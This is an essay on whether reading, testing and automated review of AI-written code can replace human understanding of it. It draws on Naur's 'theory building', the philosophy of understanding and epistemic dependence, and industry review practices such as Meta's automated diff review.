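# Whether reading and verifying AI-generated code can substitute for understanding it

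## How AI-written code is produced and checked

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, edits and runs code on instructions given in ordinary language. Agents now write much of the code in professional programming, and the people who use them spend more of their time deciding whether to accept code they did not write. They may read the code, test it, have another AI system review it, or occasionally prove mathematically that it has certain properties. Some have stopped reading it, and a few argue that nobody needs to. Large projects have always contained code that most of their programmers neither wrote nor knew well, but there was usually someone who had once known why it was written that way. For code written by an agent, there may never have been such a person.

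A program is a set of instructions, written in a programming language, that a computer carries out. A specification states what the program has to do, in ordinary language or in logic. A test runs the program, or part of it, on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A person understands a program to the extent that they can explain what it does and why it is designed that way, predict what a change would do, and modify it soundly.

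### From request to release

Take an online shop whose program charges every customer £4.99 for delivery. The owner types a request to a coding agent: make delivery free for orders over £50. The agent is a language model working in a loop. It searches the project for the place where the program sets the charge, writes an edit, runs the tests, feeds any error messages into its next attempt, and carries on until the tests pass or it hits some limit. Often it writes new tests too. Here it might add one to confirm that a £60 order ships free and another to confirm that a £20 order still costs £4.99. Then it hands back a diff, which is a list of the changed lines, with a plus sign in front of each line added and a minus sign in front of each line removed:

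```
  def delivery_charge(order):
+     if order.total >= 50:
+         return 0
      return 4.99
```

The next step is review, in which someone, usually not the author, reads the proposed change and decides whether to accept it. On most platforms, the diff appears in a pull request, a page with the changed lines, a description and space for comments. If the reviewer accepts the change, it is merged into the codebase, the shared code from which the company builds its product, and then goes out to customers.

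*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the same path at a very large company. Meta's engineers call the whole proposed change a diff and say that it "lands" when it merges. The code's author supplies a description and a test plan, reviewers comment, and the author revises until someone accepts the change or the author drops it. New code then goes out in stages while engineers watch the logs, ready to roll it back. This staged release is a further check after approval, though it exposes some users to any faults in the code.

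Meta has an agent called RACER for well-defined chores such as deleting code that a program no longer uses. Engineers write a standing prompt for each type of chore. RACER makes the change in an isolated environment, runs its checks, tries again if something fails, and submits a diff. At the time of the study, about 3,000 of these diffs landed each week, 59% without human revisions.

Software can also approve changes. Meta's RADAR system lets some changes land that no human has read. A diff from an AI source must first satisfy fixed rules, which exclude, for example, code under financial-reporting controls. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. Finally, a language model reads the changed lines. It must place every change in a safe category, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten, and find no sign of risk. A diff that passes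 these checks lands after a delay during which a human can still object.

When a fixed script makes the same mechanical edit in many places, engineers at Meta vet the script once and let the individual diffs through without an AI review of each. Each diff that a language model generates needs its own check, because the model's output varies from case to case. It seems that trusting the tool that produced the code can substitute for inspecting the code, but only when the tool behaves the same way every time.

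### Five different acts

"I checked it" can mean at least five things, and the shop's two new lines are enough to pull them apart.

Skimming the diff takes seconds. A skimmer sees that the change concerns delivery, is about the right size and touches nothing else. This check would catch an agent that had rewritten the payment page by mistake.

Reading closely means working out what each line does in each case. A close reader might notice that `>=` means "at least", so an order of exactly £50 ships free, although the owner asked for free delivery on orders *over* £50.

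The agent's two tests are correct and both pass, but neither uses £50 as an input. Tests show how the code behaves only on the inputs somebody ran, and a person has to reason from those results to the remaining inputs.

A formal proof covers more cases than testing can. It is a machine-checked derivation showing that a program meets a specification written in logic. Someone could prove that the charge is zero when the total is at least £50 and £4.99 otherwise, for every possible order, including those nobody will ever test. But someone also has to write the specification. If the agent wrote it and mistakenly put "at least" there too, the proof will succeed even though the code is wrong.

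Suppose the shop's refund code, in another file, uses the same function. When a customer returns something, the refund code recalculates the delivery charge on what the customer keeps and deducts any increase from the refund. While everybody paid £4.99, there was never an increase, so nobody thought about it. After the change, a customer who spends £60 and returns a £20 jumper gets £15.01 back. The shop may or may not want that. The diff doesn't show this effect, and a person could skim, read, test and prove things about the two new lines without discovering it. Someone who understood the program would expect it. A test of refunds would also expose it, but the person most likely to think of writing that test is someone who knows how refunds work.

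Other kinds of checking can catch errors that understanding the code does not prevent. A programmer who knows a shop's code thoroughly can still type `>=` instead of `>` when comparing a value with a £50 threshold, and a simple test at exactly £50 will catch the mistake.

Programmers can read code closely without understanding it. LaToza's *Theories of Program Comprehension in the Age of LLMs* quotes developers from a 2007 study who were trying to understand the same function. Two less experienced developers spent ten and twelve minutes reading it, and one of them then described it roughly line by line without saying what it was for. An experienced developer needed about a minute and said "this is just updating a cache", meaning a store of earlier results that saves the program from computing them again.

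### Volume and review in late 2026

AI now writes most new code at the leading AI laboratories. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* gives a figure of 80% for OpenAI. Google's share was 75% in April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, with engineers reviewing the result, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. By October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, considered the percentage no longer worth measuring, according to Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026).

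These figures come from companies describing their own products, and share of code is a crude measure. Anthropic's figure is the share of merged lines that it can attribute to Claude, and it counts a line of boilerplate the same as a line that decides who may log in. The evidence for programmers in general is weaker still. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, developers put the AI share of the code they committed at 42%, and only 48% said they always verified such code before committing it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that the 42% includes code that AI had "significantly assisted", so it is not comparable to Google's figure.

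People still intervene in the agents' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation, yet more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. The agents' performance also varies by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in November the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running trained models.

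The amount of code to check has clearly grown. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, as saying he merged 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. Over an eight-hour day, 27 pull requests would leave an average of just under 18 minutes to request and review each one.

Meta's figures are the most useful here because they come from one company's records over a whole year. Adams and colleagues report that significant lines per human-landed diff rose by 105.9%. Diffs per developer per month rose by 51%, and agents accounted for over 80% of that rise. If both figures applied to the same set of changes, each developer would be submitting roughly three times as many lines as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review.

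Meta's response was RADAR, an automated review system that has reviewed more than 535,000 diffs and landed more than 331,000. Engineers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth. But RADAR selects low-risk changes to begin with, and these should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them, so the comparison doesn't show that automated review is better than human review. Adams and colleagues say that it is not a causal estimate. The results do support the narrower claim that a company can land many carefully selected changes this way without an obvious disaster.

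LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, though 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand before it merges. 58% said that they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said that they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects will spread, which was also the problem in the shop's refund example.

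The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, a vendor of AI code review, which benefits if human reviewers appear overstretched. The 26% includes only people who were *very* confident, and it measures how sure they felt, which may be a poor guide to how much they understood. Still, if the answers are roughly right, many people are reading and approving code without feeling that they understand it as well as they would a colleague's. Skipping review altogether seems to be less common but growing. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from Faros, another company that sells into this market, in which pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3%. Osmani says that nobody decided on this and that reviewers just couldn't keep up.

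How much this matters depends on the purpose of review. If the purpose is to find defects, a machine that finds as many as human reviewers do can replace them. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge, and the company's retrospective analysis found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, argues that review also spread knowledge of the code within teams and gave them a sense of shared ownership. An automated reviewer could find every defect without teaching the team anything about the code, and Houck notes that RADAR's developers see a risk to that knowledge as automation expands.

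Whether checking can justify using the code is a separate question from whether it can provide what understanding provides, and answering one does not necessarily settle the other. The shop's owner, about to release the new delivery rule, wants to know whether these tests and this review make it reasonable to expect that the program will do what the shop wants. They might, even if nobody involved could explain the program. But someone who has to rewrite the refund policy next spring, or find out at midnight why customers are complaining, needs to know how the parts fit together and why somebody made them that way. One Anthropic employee describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and a record of passed tests is not much help on such a day. The computer scientist Peter Naur called the missing knowledge the theory of a program, and thought nobody could fully write it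 down.

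## What it means to understand a program

Naur (1985) argues in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the knowledge in programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He calls this knowledge a "theory," a slightly misleading word because it suggests something on paper.

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, a person who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, defend it and answer questions about it. Much intelligent behaviour involves no theory. For example, someone may tell good jokes and notice when one falls flat without being able to say what went wrong. A theory can be about something as ordinary as planning where to put the furniture, which is one of Naur's examples.

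A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part of it corresponds to in the world, and where, if anywhere, the program deals with a given aspect of the world. They can explain why each part is the way it is. They can also see how a new requirement resembles what the program already does, and so where to make the change. Naur held that in all three respects the programmer's knowledge goes beyond anything in the documents.

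In the online shop, someone with the theory would know that one function determined both what to charge for a new delivery and what to take back on a return. They would ask the owner about refunds before changing the code.

Naur's main evidence is a case involving a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Group A had written a compiler for a language L, and it worked very well. Group B had to write one for a different computer and a modestly extended language, L + M, and decided to start from A's. Their contract gave them the annotated program text, full documentation, much additional written discussion of the design, and A's personal advice. B worked out how to add the extensions and sent the proposals to A for review. In several major cases, B had ignored facilities that were built into the compiler's structure and described at length in its documentation,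 and had instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. A's members saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

After B finished their compiler, other programmers in the same organisation took it over without A's guidance. About ten years later, a member of A found that the original structure was still visible, but many different kinds of additions had made it useless.

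B's patches may well have worked. Naur says that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce correct behavior. Some of these fit the program's design, while others are added on without regard for it. Testing the compiler's output would not have revealed the difference, and B couldn't see it even after reading everything.

This is thin evidence. It is an anecdote, and the people who judged B's patches to be ruinous had created the design themselves, so they may not have been impartial. Naur has a second case, a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's programmers who diagnosed faults had worked on the system full-time since the design stage. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would be useful. Programmers at the sites using the system had documentation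 and full guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems that the producer's programmers solved easily. Perhaps the documentation was poor, or the site programmers were less able. But programmers who have inherited a large program will recognize the pattern.

### Could somebody write the theory down?

Naur also makes a much stronger claim, that nobody could express the theory as a set of rules even in principle. The argument goes roughly like this:

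1. To have the theory of a program, a person must be able to recognise when a new demand resembles something the program already handles.
2. Nobody can state criteria for this kind of resemblance, any more than for the resemblance between faces, tunes or the tastes of wines.
3. A set of rules can include only what somebody can state criteria for.
4. So no set of rules contains the whole theory.

Naur illustrates the first premise with Newton's mechanics. A student who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration doesn't have Newton's theory until they can see that it applies to both a swinging pendulum and an orbiting planet.

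An older argument of Ryle's, which Naur also uses, is behind this. People can follow rules well or badly. If following a rule well meant following a further rule about how to follow it, they would need another rule for that one, and so on for ever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* notes that philosophers still disagree about how to reconstruct the argument. Even read charitably, it shows only that readers of a document must bring some skill that they did not get from reading rules. Group B presumably had plenty of that skill, since they went on to build a working compiler. The argument does not rule out a document from which skilled readers could get the whole theory, so it is not enough to establish Naur's claim.

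The second premise is much less plausible now that software can recognise faces. Software is a finite set of instructions and numbers, so criteria for the resemblance between faces do exist in a form that a machine can apply, although no person could write them out by hand or learn much from reading them. Naur could still claim that people cannot state such criteria to each other in a usable form. This weaker claim is enough to support most of his practical advice, but not his conclusion that the theory "could not conceivably be expressed" and belongs only to human beings.

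The compiler story doesn't quite fit the strong claim either. When B proposed patches, A's members told B what was wrong with them and what to do instead, presumably in words. But A could not have written down in advance a reply to every proposal that anyone might make. Naur comes close to this view when he says that a person with a theory can produce presentations of it in response to questions or demands. On this weaker reading, the theory of a program is an ability to answer an open-ended range of questions about it, and any document contains only some of the answers. This reading seems right, and it doesn't require that anything be impossible to put into words.

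### Knowing that, and understanding why

Epistemologists have been trying for decades to say what an ability like this consists of, mostly without programs in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) begins by contrasting understanding with ordinary knowledge. A person can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, without knowing anything about why. Understanding seems harder to get, and it usually involves grasping how several things are connected.

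Knowing the cause of something may not be enough to understand it. Bradford Skow describes a person who knows that a strip of litmus paper turned red because somebody dipped it in acid, but has no idea how acid does that. Skow says this person knows why the paper turned red without understanding why. Stephen Grimm thinks this standard would rule out most everyday understanding, including that of a cook who knows that onions are making their eyes water. A programmer is often in the cook's position. If a colleague says that the site is slow because the cache is off, the programmer then knows why it is slow, but whether they understand why seems to depend on what else they can do.

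Alison Hills has a list of what else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sets out six abilities that Hills considers necessary for understanding why something is so, and they are easier to follow in a case. Take the shop customer who returned a £20 jumper from a £60 order and got only £15.01 back, because the £40 left no longer qualified for free delivery. On Hills's account, somebody who understands why this happened can:

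- follow that explanation when a colleague gives it;
- give it in their own words;
- work out from the way the refund code operates that the customer will get £15.01;
- work out what would happen in a similar case, for instance that with a threshold of £30 the customer would have got the full £20;
- start from the £15.01 and find the explanation;
- find the explanation in a similar case. If another customer with free delivery returned a £15 scarf and got the full £15, that customer must have kept at least £50 worth of goods.

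A person who lacks any of these six abilities doesn't understand, though Hills allows that each comes in degrees and that some cases may require additional ones.

The ability to handle similar cases is the hardest to fake, because a person can memorise an explanation but not the answers to variations nobody has thought of yet. Car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of one they have never seen before. In later work, Grimm says such people grasp dependence, meaning how changing one part of a system would or wouldn't change the others. This account suits programs unusually well, because a programmer can change one part and see what happens to the rest.

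It is less clear that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that it is, mainly against Jonathan Kvanvig. In Grimm's example, Becky sees a blacksmith's hammer come down on a chestnut, sees the chestnut shatter, and correctly concludes that the hammer broke it. But this blacksmith usually heats the anvil until the chestnuts burst by themselves, and times the hammer to touch them at that moment. Becky happened to walk in on a day when the anvil was cold. On most other days she would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong, so Grimm says that she neither knows nor understands why the chestnut broke. Kvanvig holds that where a person's beliefs came from doesn't matter to understanding, provided that the beliefs are true and the person sees how they fit together.

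A programmer could be in Becky's position. Suppose a maintainer reads and believes a comment that gives the reason a function skips certain orders. Somebody pasted the comment in from another file, and by coincidence it is true here as well. Kvanvig would presumably allow that the maintainer can understand the function and Grimm would not, but either way the maintainer will make correct predictions about it. They lack a good reason for their confidence, though, since they would have been just as confident if the comment had been false. We can count that as a serious fault in their *assurance* without settling whether they understand the function. A person who correctly answers twenty questions about altered cases is also unlikely to have done so by coincidence.

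### Truth, degrees and the feeling of understanding

Philosophers disagree about how accurate a person's beliefs about something, such as a program, must be for that person to understand it. Catherine Elgin thinks that people can understand a subject even if they are wrong about something quite central to it. A child who believes that humans descended from apes is wrong, strictly speaking, but has a better grasp of evolution than a child who believes that humans did not evolve. Kvanvig is stricter and allows false beliefs only about peripheral matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has explained what makes a belief central.

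Programmers often hold useful false beliefs. Most people who read `return 4.99` in the shop's code will take the number to be exactly 4.99, but in most programming languages the computer stores a binary number extremely close to it. The mistake is harmless when someone is explaining the delivery charge, but it can cause a bug if the same person writes code that tests whether two totals are exactly equal. So whether a belief about a program is central or peripheral seems to depend on the question somebody is trying to answer.

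Hannon (2019) notes in *What's the Point of Understanding?* that almost everyone in this debate agrees that understanding comes in degrees. In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala (2024) propose five levels of understanding an algorithm, a step-by-step method of calculation. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until nothing is left over.

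| Level | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get the right answer in simple cases | Find the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 |
| 2 | Show each step | Do the same for 462 and 948, with working |
| 3 | State the whole method | Write a function that works for any two integers |
| 4 | Explain it, or find a case with a given property | Find the number below 55 that, paired with 55, takes the most steps |
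| 5 | Reason about changes to the method or its inputs | Say whether doubling the larger number always means more divisions |

The answer at level 4 is 34. At level 5 it is no, because 3 and 2 take two divisions, while 6 and 2 take only one. Reid and Vempala point out that a fixed script could manage the first three levels, which is a good reason to give them little weight. They also say that the levels do not formally follow from one another, so a person might be able to explain why the method works and still be unable to code it. For programs, though, the scale leaves out the first thing Naur required, which is relating the program to the world. A person can reach level 5 without doing this, because Euclid's method doesn't deal with anything like customers or a refund policy.

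Christoph Kelp argues that how much understanding someone needs before we can say, without qualification, that they understand depends on the situation. The ideal is complete knowledge in which everything connects to everything it should, and a person understands outright if they are close enough to that ideal to succeed at whatever tasks the situation requires. Hannon's hypothesis, which might explain why people talk this way, is that we say someone "understands" mainly to identify a person who can give good explanations. On a software team, "Priya understands the billing code" means, almost literally, "ask Priya". Whether she understands it well enough to be worth asking depends on what the person asking wants to find out.

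People are poor judges of their own understanding. The philosopher Henk de Regt argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. In an example from Grimm, you open the refrigerator, find it dark and warm, and notice that it is unplugged, so you think you understand why it stopped. In fact a short circuit stopped it, and somebody unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. Your mistaken explanation would feel the same as a correct one. Linda Zagzebski has defended the opposite view, that nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. That may be true of simple concepts, but it is hard to believe about software, where a programmer can fix what seems to be the obvious cause of a crash and then watch the program crash again.

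### How researchers on programming define it

In *Source Code Comprehension*, Wyrich (2023) imagines a museum visitor who finds a page of code hanging among the paintings, looks at it for about half a minute, announces that he understands, and walks on. Any programmer will doubt him, but Wyrich argues that researchers could not easily have said what he was missing. They had run experiments on code comprehension for decades, but hardly any of the studies defined the term, so in practice it meant whatever the experiment's task measured.

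In *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding*, Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster (1993) write that a person understands a program when they can relate its structures to what they know about the world. A later version of the paper, *Program Understanding and the Concept Assignment Problem*, adds the test that the person must be able to explain the program in terms that differ in kind from the words of the source code. Saying that the program "reserves an airline seat" passes this test, but saying that it calls `reserve` with the seat and the customer if a seat is available does not. The test therefore rules out line-by-line paraphrase, which can sound a lot like an explanation.

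It doesn't say what a good explanation has to contain. Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, goes further into this, using a 15-line program in the business language COBOL. The program reads a file of clients and their orders for the month, and prints the average order among the clients who ordered something. Here is a simplified version in Python:

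```
clients = 0
inactive = 0
total = 0
for record in order_file:
    clients = clients + 1
    total = total + record.quantity
    if record.quantity == 0:
        inactive = inactive + 1
print(total / (clients - inactive))
```

Pennington describes a program that computes an average in four ways: by its goals (computing the average requires a sum and a count), by what happens to each piece of data, by the order in which the steps run, and by what the program does under each set of conditions. Each description makes some facts obvious and others hard to see. The order of the steps is visible in the code, but a reader has to work out that the sum and the count are both needed for the final division.

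A reader can therefore form two different mental models. One is a model of the text, in which the program runs through the records, adds to its counters and divides. The other is a model of the situation, in which a business has clients, some of them bought nothing this month, and somebody wants to know how much the rest typically ordered. Pennington's *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1986) reports that the programmers who understood best kept relating the two models, while the weakest tended to rely on one. Stanley Letovsky, another researcher of the period, thought a complete mental model includes the program's goals, its implementation and an explanation of how they are linked. This is close to Naur's requirement that a programmer be able to go from the world to the code and back.

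Wyrich defines understanding a program as both the activity of working out what source code means and the degree to which the person succeeds. That meaning can be what the code does, what it should do, or what its author intended. Researchers should judge success against the developer's goals. A developer looking for one bug will form a different mental model from one trying to learn the whole program, and shouldn't be penalized for leaving things out.

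Wyrich also reports that the few studies comparing common measures of comprehension overwhelmingly found that the measures do not correlate with each other. Some of the measures may be bad, but if understanding a program were a single quantity, like height, even rough measures of it would probably agree to some extent. The result makes more sense if different measures test the ability to answer different questions.

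### A working definition and four hard cases

These accounts support defining understanding as the ability to explain a program, predict what a change would do and modify the program soundly. They add that a person has this ability for a given set of questions and tasks, and to a greater or lesser degree. A sound change does what people want, leaves the rest of the program working and fits the design; group B fell short on the last of these.

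On this definition, the person may look at the code, as Naur's fault-finders did, because understanding a program doesn't require memorizing it. But they have to manage in the time the task allows. A good programmer could come to understand almost any program of moderate size in a free month. That ability to learn is valuable, but it doesn't help when the site is down at midnight. The person may also ask other people. Philosophers dispute whether one person can pass understanding to another by telling them things, but here an answer from someone else counts to the extent that the person can use it to work out the answers to related questions.

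Suppose first that someone has memorised all nine lines of the Python version of Pennington's short program and can recite them. They have all the information in the text, but can do little more than say what a given line is. They would not count as understanding the program on any account discussed here.

Someone who can trace each line without knowing what the program is for is much better off. They will find that in a month when nobody orders anything, `clients - inactive` is zero, so the program tries to divide by zero and crashes. People who know only the program's purpose could easily miss this fault. The person tracing the code could also prevent the crash, but would have to guess whether the report should show a zero, a blank or a message.

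Another fault that tracing won't reveal is that the program treats every record as one client. Suppose one client orders 10 items in two batches of 5 and another orders 20. As long as the sales department enters one total for each client, the program prints an average of 15. If the department starts entering each batch separately, there are three records and the average falls to 10. Every line still does what it did before, so someone tracing the program can explain where the 10 came from but has no reason to think that anything is wrong.

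The sales manager can say at once that 10 is the wrong answer, because the manager knows what the average is for and that both clients bought as much as ever, but has no idea that the program counts records. The manager understands enough to judge the output but not nearly enough to repair the program, and a coding agent changes this less than it might appear to. The manager could ask an agent for a fix and would quite likely get one that works. But a fix that counts distinct clients and a fix that merely merges this month's duplicate record would both print 15, and the manager couldn't tell which one the agent had made and, unlike group B, would have no group A to ask.

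By this definition, someone who wrote a program three years ago and now remembers nothing about how it works no longer understands it for most purposes, because understanding is something a person has or lacks now. In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, and it would seem to die just the same if the team stayed together but forgot the theory. The author may relearn the code faster than a stranger would, since the names and habits in it are their own, but until then they can't predict much.

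But people seldom forget everything about a program equally. The author may have forgotten every detail of the code and still remember that the sales department used to type in one line per client, because somebody there had insisted on it. That agreement made counting records a good way to count clients, but it isn't recorded in the nine lines. When the average falls from 15 to 10, this author could be more useful than the person who can trace every line.

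Whether someone understands a program depends on what the understanding is for. The tracer understands it well enough to fix a crash, the manager well enough to reject a report, and the author well enough to explain an old decision. The job determines which questions a person must be able to answer, so nobody can claim to understand a program by choosing easy ones. Some jobs require far more answers than others. A programmer who has to convert the nine lines into another language needs to know little beyond what the lines do, but someone who will be responsible for the program for the next five years needs to be ready for requests that nobody can list in advance.

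## Relying on code without understanding it

Few programmers have read the compiler they use. They have read little of their libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that many programs share, and they build on colleagues' code that they have never opened. If this is acceptable, why hold an agent's code to a higher standard? The argument goes:

1. Programmers already depend on compilers, libraries and colleagues' code that they have never read.
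2. They are justified in doing so.
3. Code from a coding agent is similar in the respects that justify this dependence.
4. So programmers may also use an agent's code without understanding it.

All programmers depend on code they haven't read. The nine-line program that averages clients' orders ends by calling `print`, which relies on Python's own code, an operating system and the circuits of a chip. It is less clear whether programmers are justified in depending on unread code, since they could all be careless.

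### Believing what somebody else has checked

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defends this kind of reliance in general, arguing that a person can have good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to think that someone else has evidence for it. This holds even if they cannot collect, judge or understand the evidence themselves. For example, Hardwig believes that relativity is correct but cannot follow the mathematics.

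The main argument for relying on code without understanding it is that requiring people to check everything themselves would have absurd results. People in a complex society collectively know far more than any one of them could check. If it were irrational to believe anything without having the evidence oneself, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society discovered more. People who insisted on checking everything would also end up with cruder beliefs. For example, a programmer who distrusts the standard encryption library and writes a replacement will very probably make the software less secure.

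One of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper with 99 authors that reported 47 sightings of a rare particle event. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One group spent about 60 more analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", or the whole group knows it and no single member does. People build large software systems in much the same way.

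But Hardwig says a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. For a compiler, it ends with the people who designed and tested it. In the online shop, the owner relies on the agent's report that the new delivery rule works. The agent's two tests provide evidence about new orders, but nobody has evidence that refunds still work as the shop wants. A hurried human colleague could have left the same gap, so Hardwig's condition doesn't rule out relying on agents. But "the agent checked it" is too vague to justify much until somebody says what the agent checked.

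Such a chain gives a person justified belief, which may come without understanding. Hardwig imagines hearing from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle, while having no idea what a quark is. Even if this counts as knowledge, it would not equip someone to repair a particle accelerator.

### When nobody can follow the steps

Hardwig's physicists could, as a group, follow their own work. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, discusses computations that no group of people could follow. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of that. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they run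 through too many steps too fast.

Coding agents involve both kinds of opacity. The language model does an enormous amount of arithmetic to produce each word, and nobody can check it step by step. But the two lines of code it produces are opaque to the shop's owner only until somebody reads and explains them. A climate scientist cannot follow every step of a simulation, whereas a programmer who leaves two lines unread has chosen to. As the code grows, reading and understanding all of it becomes less practical, and at a million lines it is nearly impossible.

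In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) accept that simulations are opaque but argue that their results can still be believed. On their view, *computational reliabilism*, a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. One good espresso might be luck, but if a reliable machine made it, the next cup will probably be good too, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

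Older versions of reliabilism require only that the process is reliable, whether or not anyone has reason to think so. Durán and Formanek also require researchers to be able to give reasons for trusting the method they use to establish reliability. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that where an error could have serious moral or legal consequences, the people responsible cannot simply assume that a system's results are correct.

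The reasons can come from four places:

- checks of the program against its mathematical model, and of the model against measurements;
- agreement between models built in different ways;
- the past successes and failures of the techniques used;
- the judgement of experts, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself.

In their example of agreement, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy gave nearly the same timing for its peak, though they differed by 5–10% on how much of the population it would affect. The shop's owner could similarly have three agents write the delivery rule separately, then run all three versions on the same orders. If two versions use `>=` and one uses `>`, they will give different results for an order of exactly £50, and the owner will learn that the rule for that case needs to be decided. But if none of the three handles refunds, their agreement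 is no evidence that refunds work, and models trained on similar material may well make the same omissions.

Durán and Formanek wrote about simulations, but Durán has since extended their view to algorithms in general. The view supports the claim that people may rely on compilers and libraries they have never read, since there is plenty of evidence that the good ones work. It also allows people to rely on an agent if there is comparable evidence about that agent.

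*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), which Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes, concludes that no amount of scrutiny of source code can protect people from using code they have no reason to trust. This warning seems to count against all reliance on code without understanding it, and it applies just as much to people who read the code. Someone who studies both of the shop's new lines, or even writes them, still runs them using a compiler or interpreter, an operating system and a chip that they have not inspected. Reading code therefore reduces the amount of unread software a person relies on but does not eliminate it.

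Taken strictly, the warning would apply to almost everyone who uses a computer, so it can't be an objection to agents in particular. Thompson suggests in his abstract that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. The shop would find this advice hard to follow, because nobody wrote the delivery rule in the usual sense. The agent's vendor trained the model but has never seen the shop's code.

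### Compiler, library, colleague, agent

Whether agents are similar enough depends on what makes the familiar kinds of dependence reasonable. Five features seem to do most of the work.

| | Compiler | Widely used library | Colleague | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined input language | Yes | Yes, a list of functions and what each accepts | No | No |
| Promise to preserve meaning | Yes | Documented behaviour for each function | No, only an effort to do what was meant | No, only an effort to do what was meant |
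| Same output each time | Normally | Normally, for a given version | No | Often not |
| Many independent users of the same artefact | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Of the agent, yes; of the code it writes, usually no |
| Someone answerable | Its developers | Its maintainers, who may be volunteers | The colleague | Whoever accepts the code |

A compiler accepts programs in a language with written rules and rejects text that breaks its grammar. Its developers promise that the machine instructions will follow those rules. Compilers have bugs, and some languages leave certain cases undefined. But if a correct program contains `>` and the compiled version behaves as if it contained `>=`, everyone can agree that the compiler is at fault.

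The owner's request, free delivery on orders over £50, has no such rules behind it. An agent that turns "over" into "at least" has made a plain mistake. But if a discount code brings a £55 basket down to £48, the wording doesn't settle whether the order qualifies. The agent has to choose, and it may do so without telling anyone. *What Is Code? (2026)* describes how a model has to guess the design the programmer intends when a request is vague or inconsistent.

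How much a model has to guess depends on the task. Joshi and Fowler (2025), in *Conversation*, distinguish between working out a program's basic concepts and applying concepts that a team has already named, tested and understood. Joshi thinks models can reliably generate the largely routine code needed to apply established concepts, because the request refers to things with settled meanings. If the shop already has nine delivery rules that all follow one pattern, a request for a tenth leaves the model much less to guess than a request for the first. The comparison with a compiler has some merit for work like that.

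Repeatability matters because it makes past results evidence about future ones. A programmer who has compiled a hundred loops has good reason to expect the next one to compile correctly. If "free over £50" and "no charge above £50" can produce different programs, then success with one request is weaker evidence about the other, even if the agent can be set to answer identical requests identically. For the same reason, Meta's engineers vet a fixed script once and for all, but don't do this for a language model. However, the variation is only in how the code gets written, and once the delivery function exists, it is as repeatable as code written by anyone else.

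Libraries also benefit from having many users. Thousands of companies run the same code, so when someone reports a fault, the correction can reach all of them. This can be slow. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, a very widely used encryption library, for about two years. Still, each user benefits from extensive testing by others. An agent may have just as many users, but they receive different code. Their experience is evidence that the agent usually does such tasks well, but none of them has run this shop's delivery function, so the shop's customers will be the first to try it at length.

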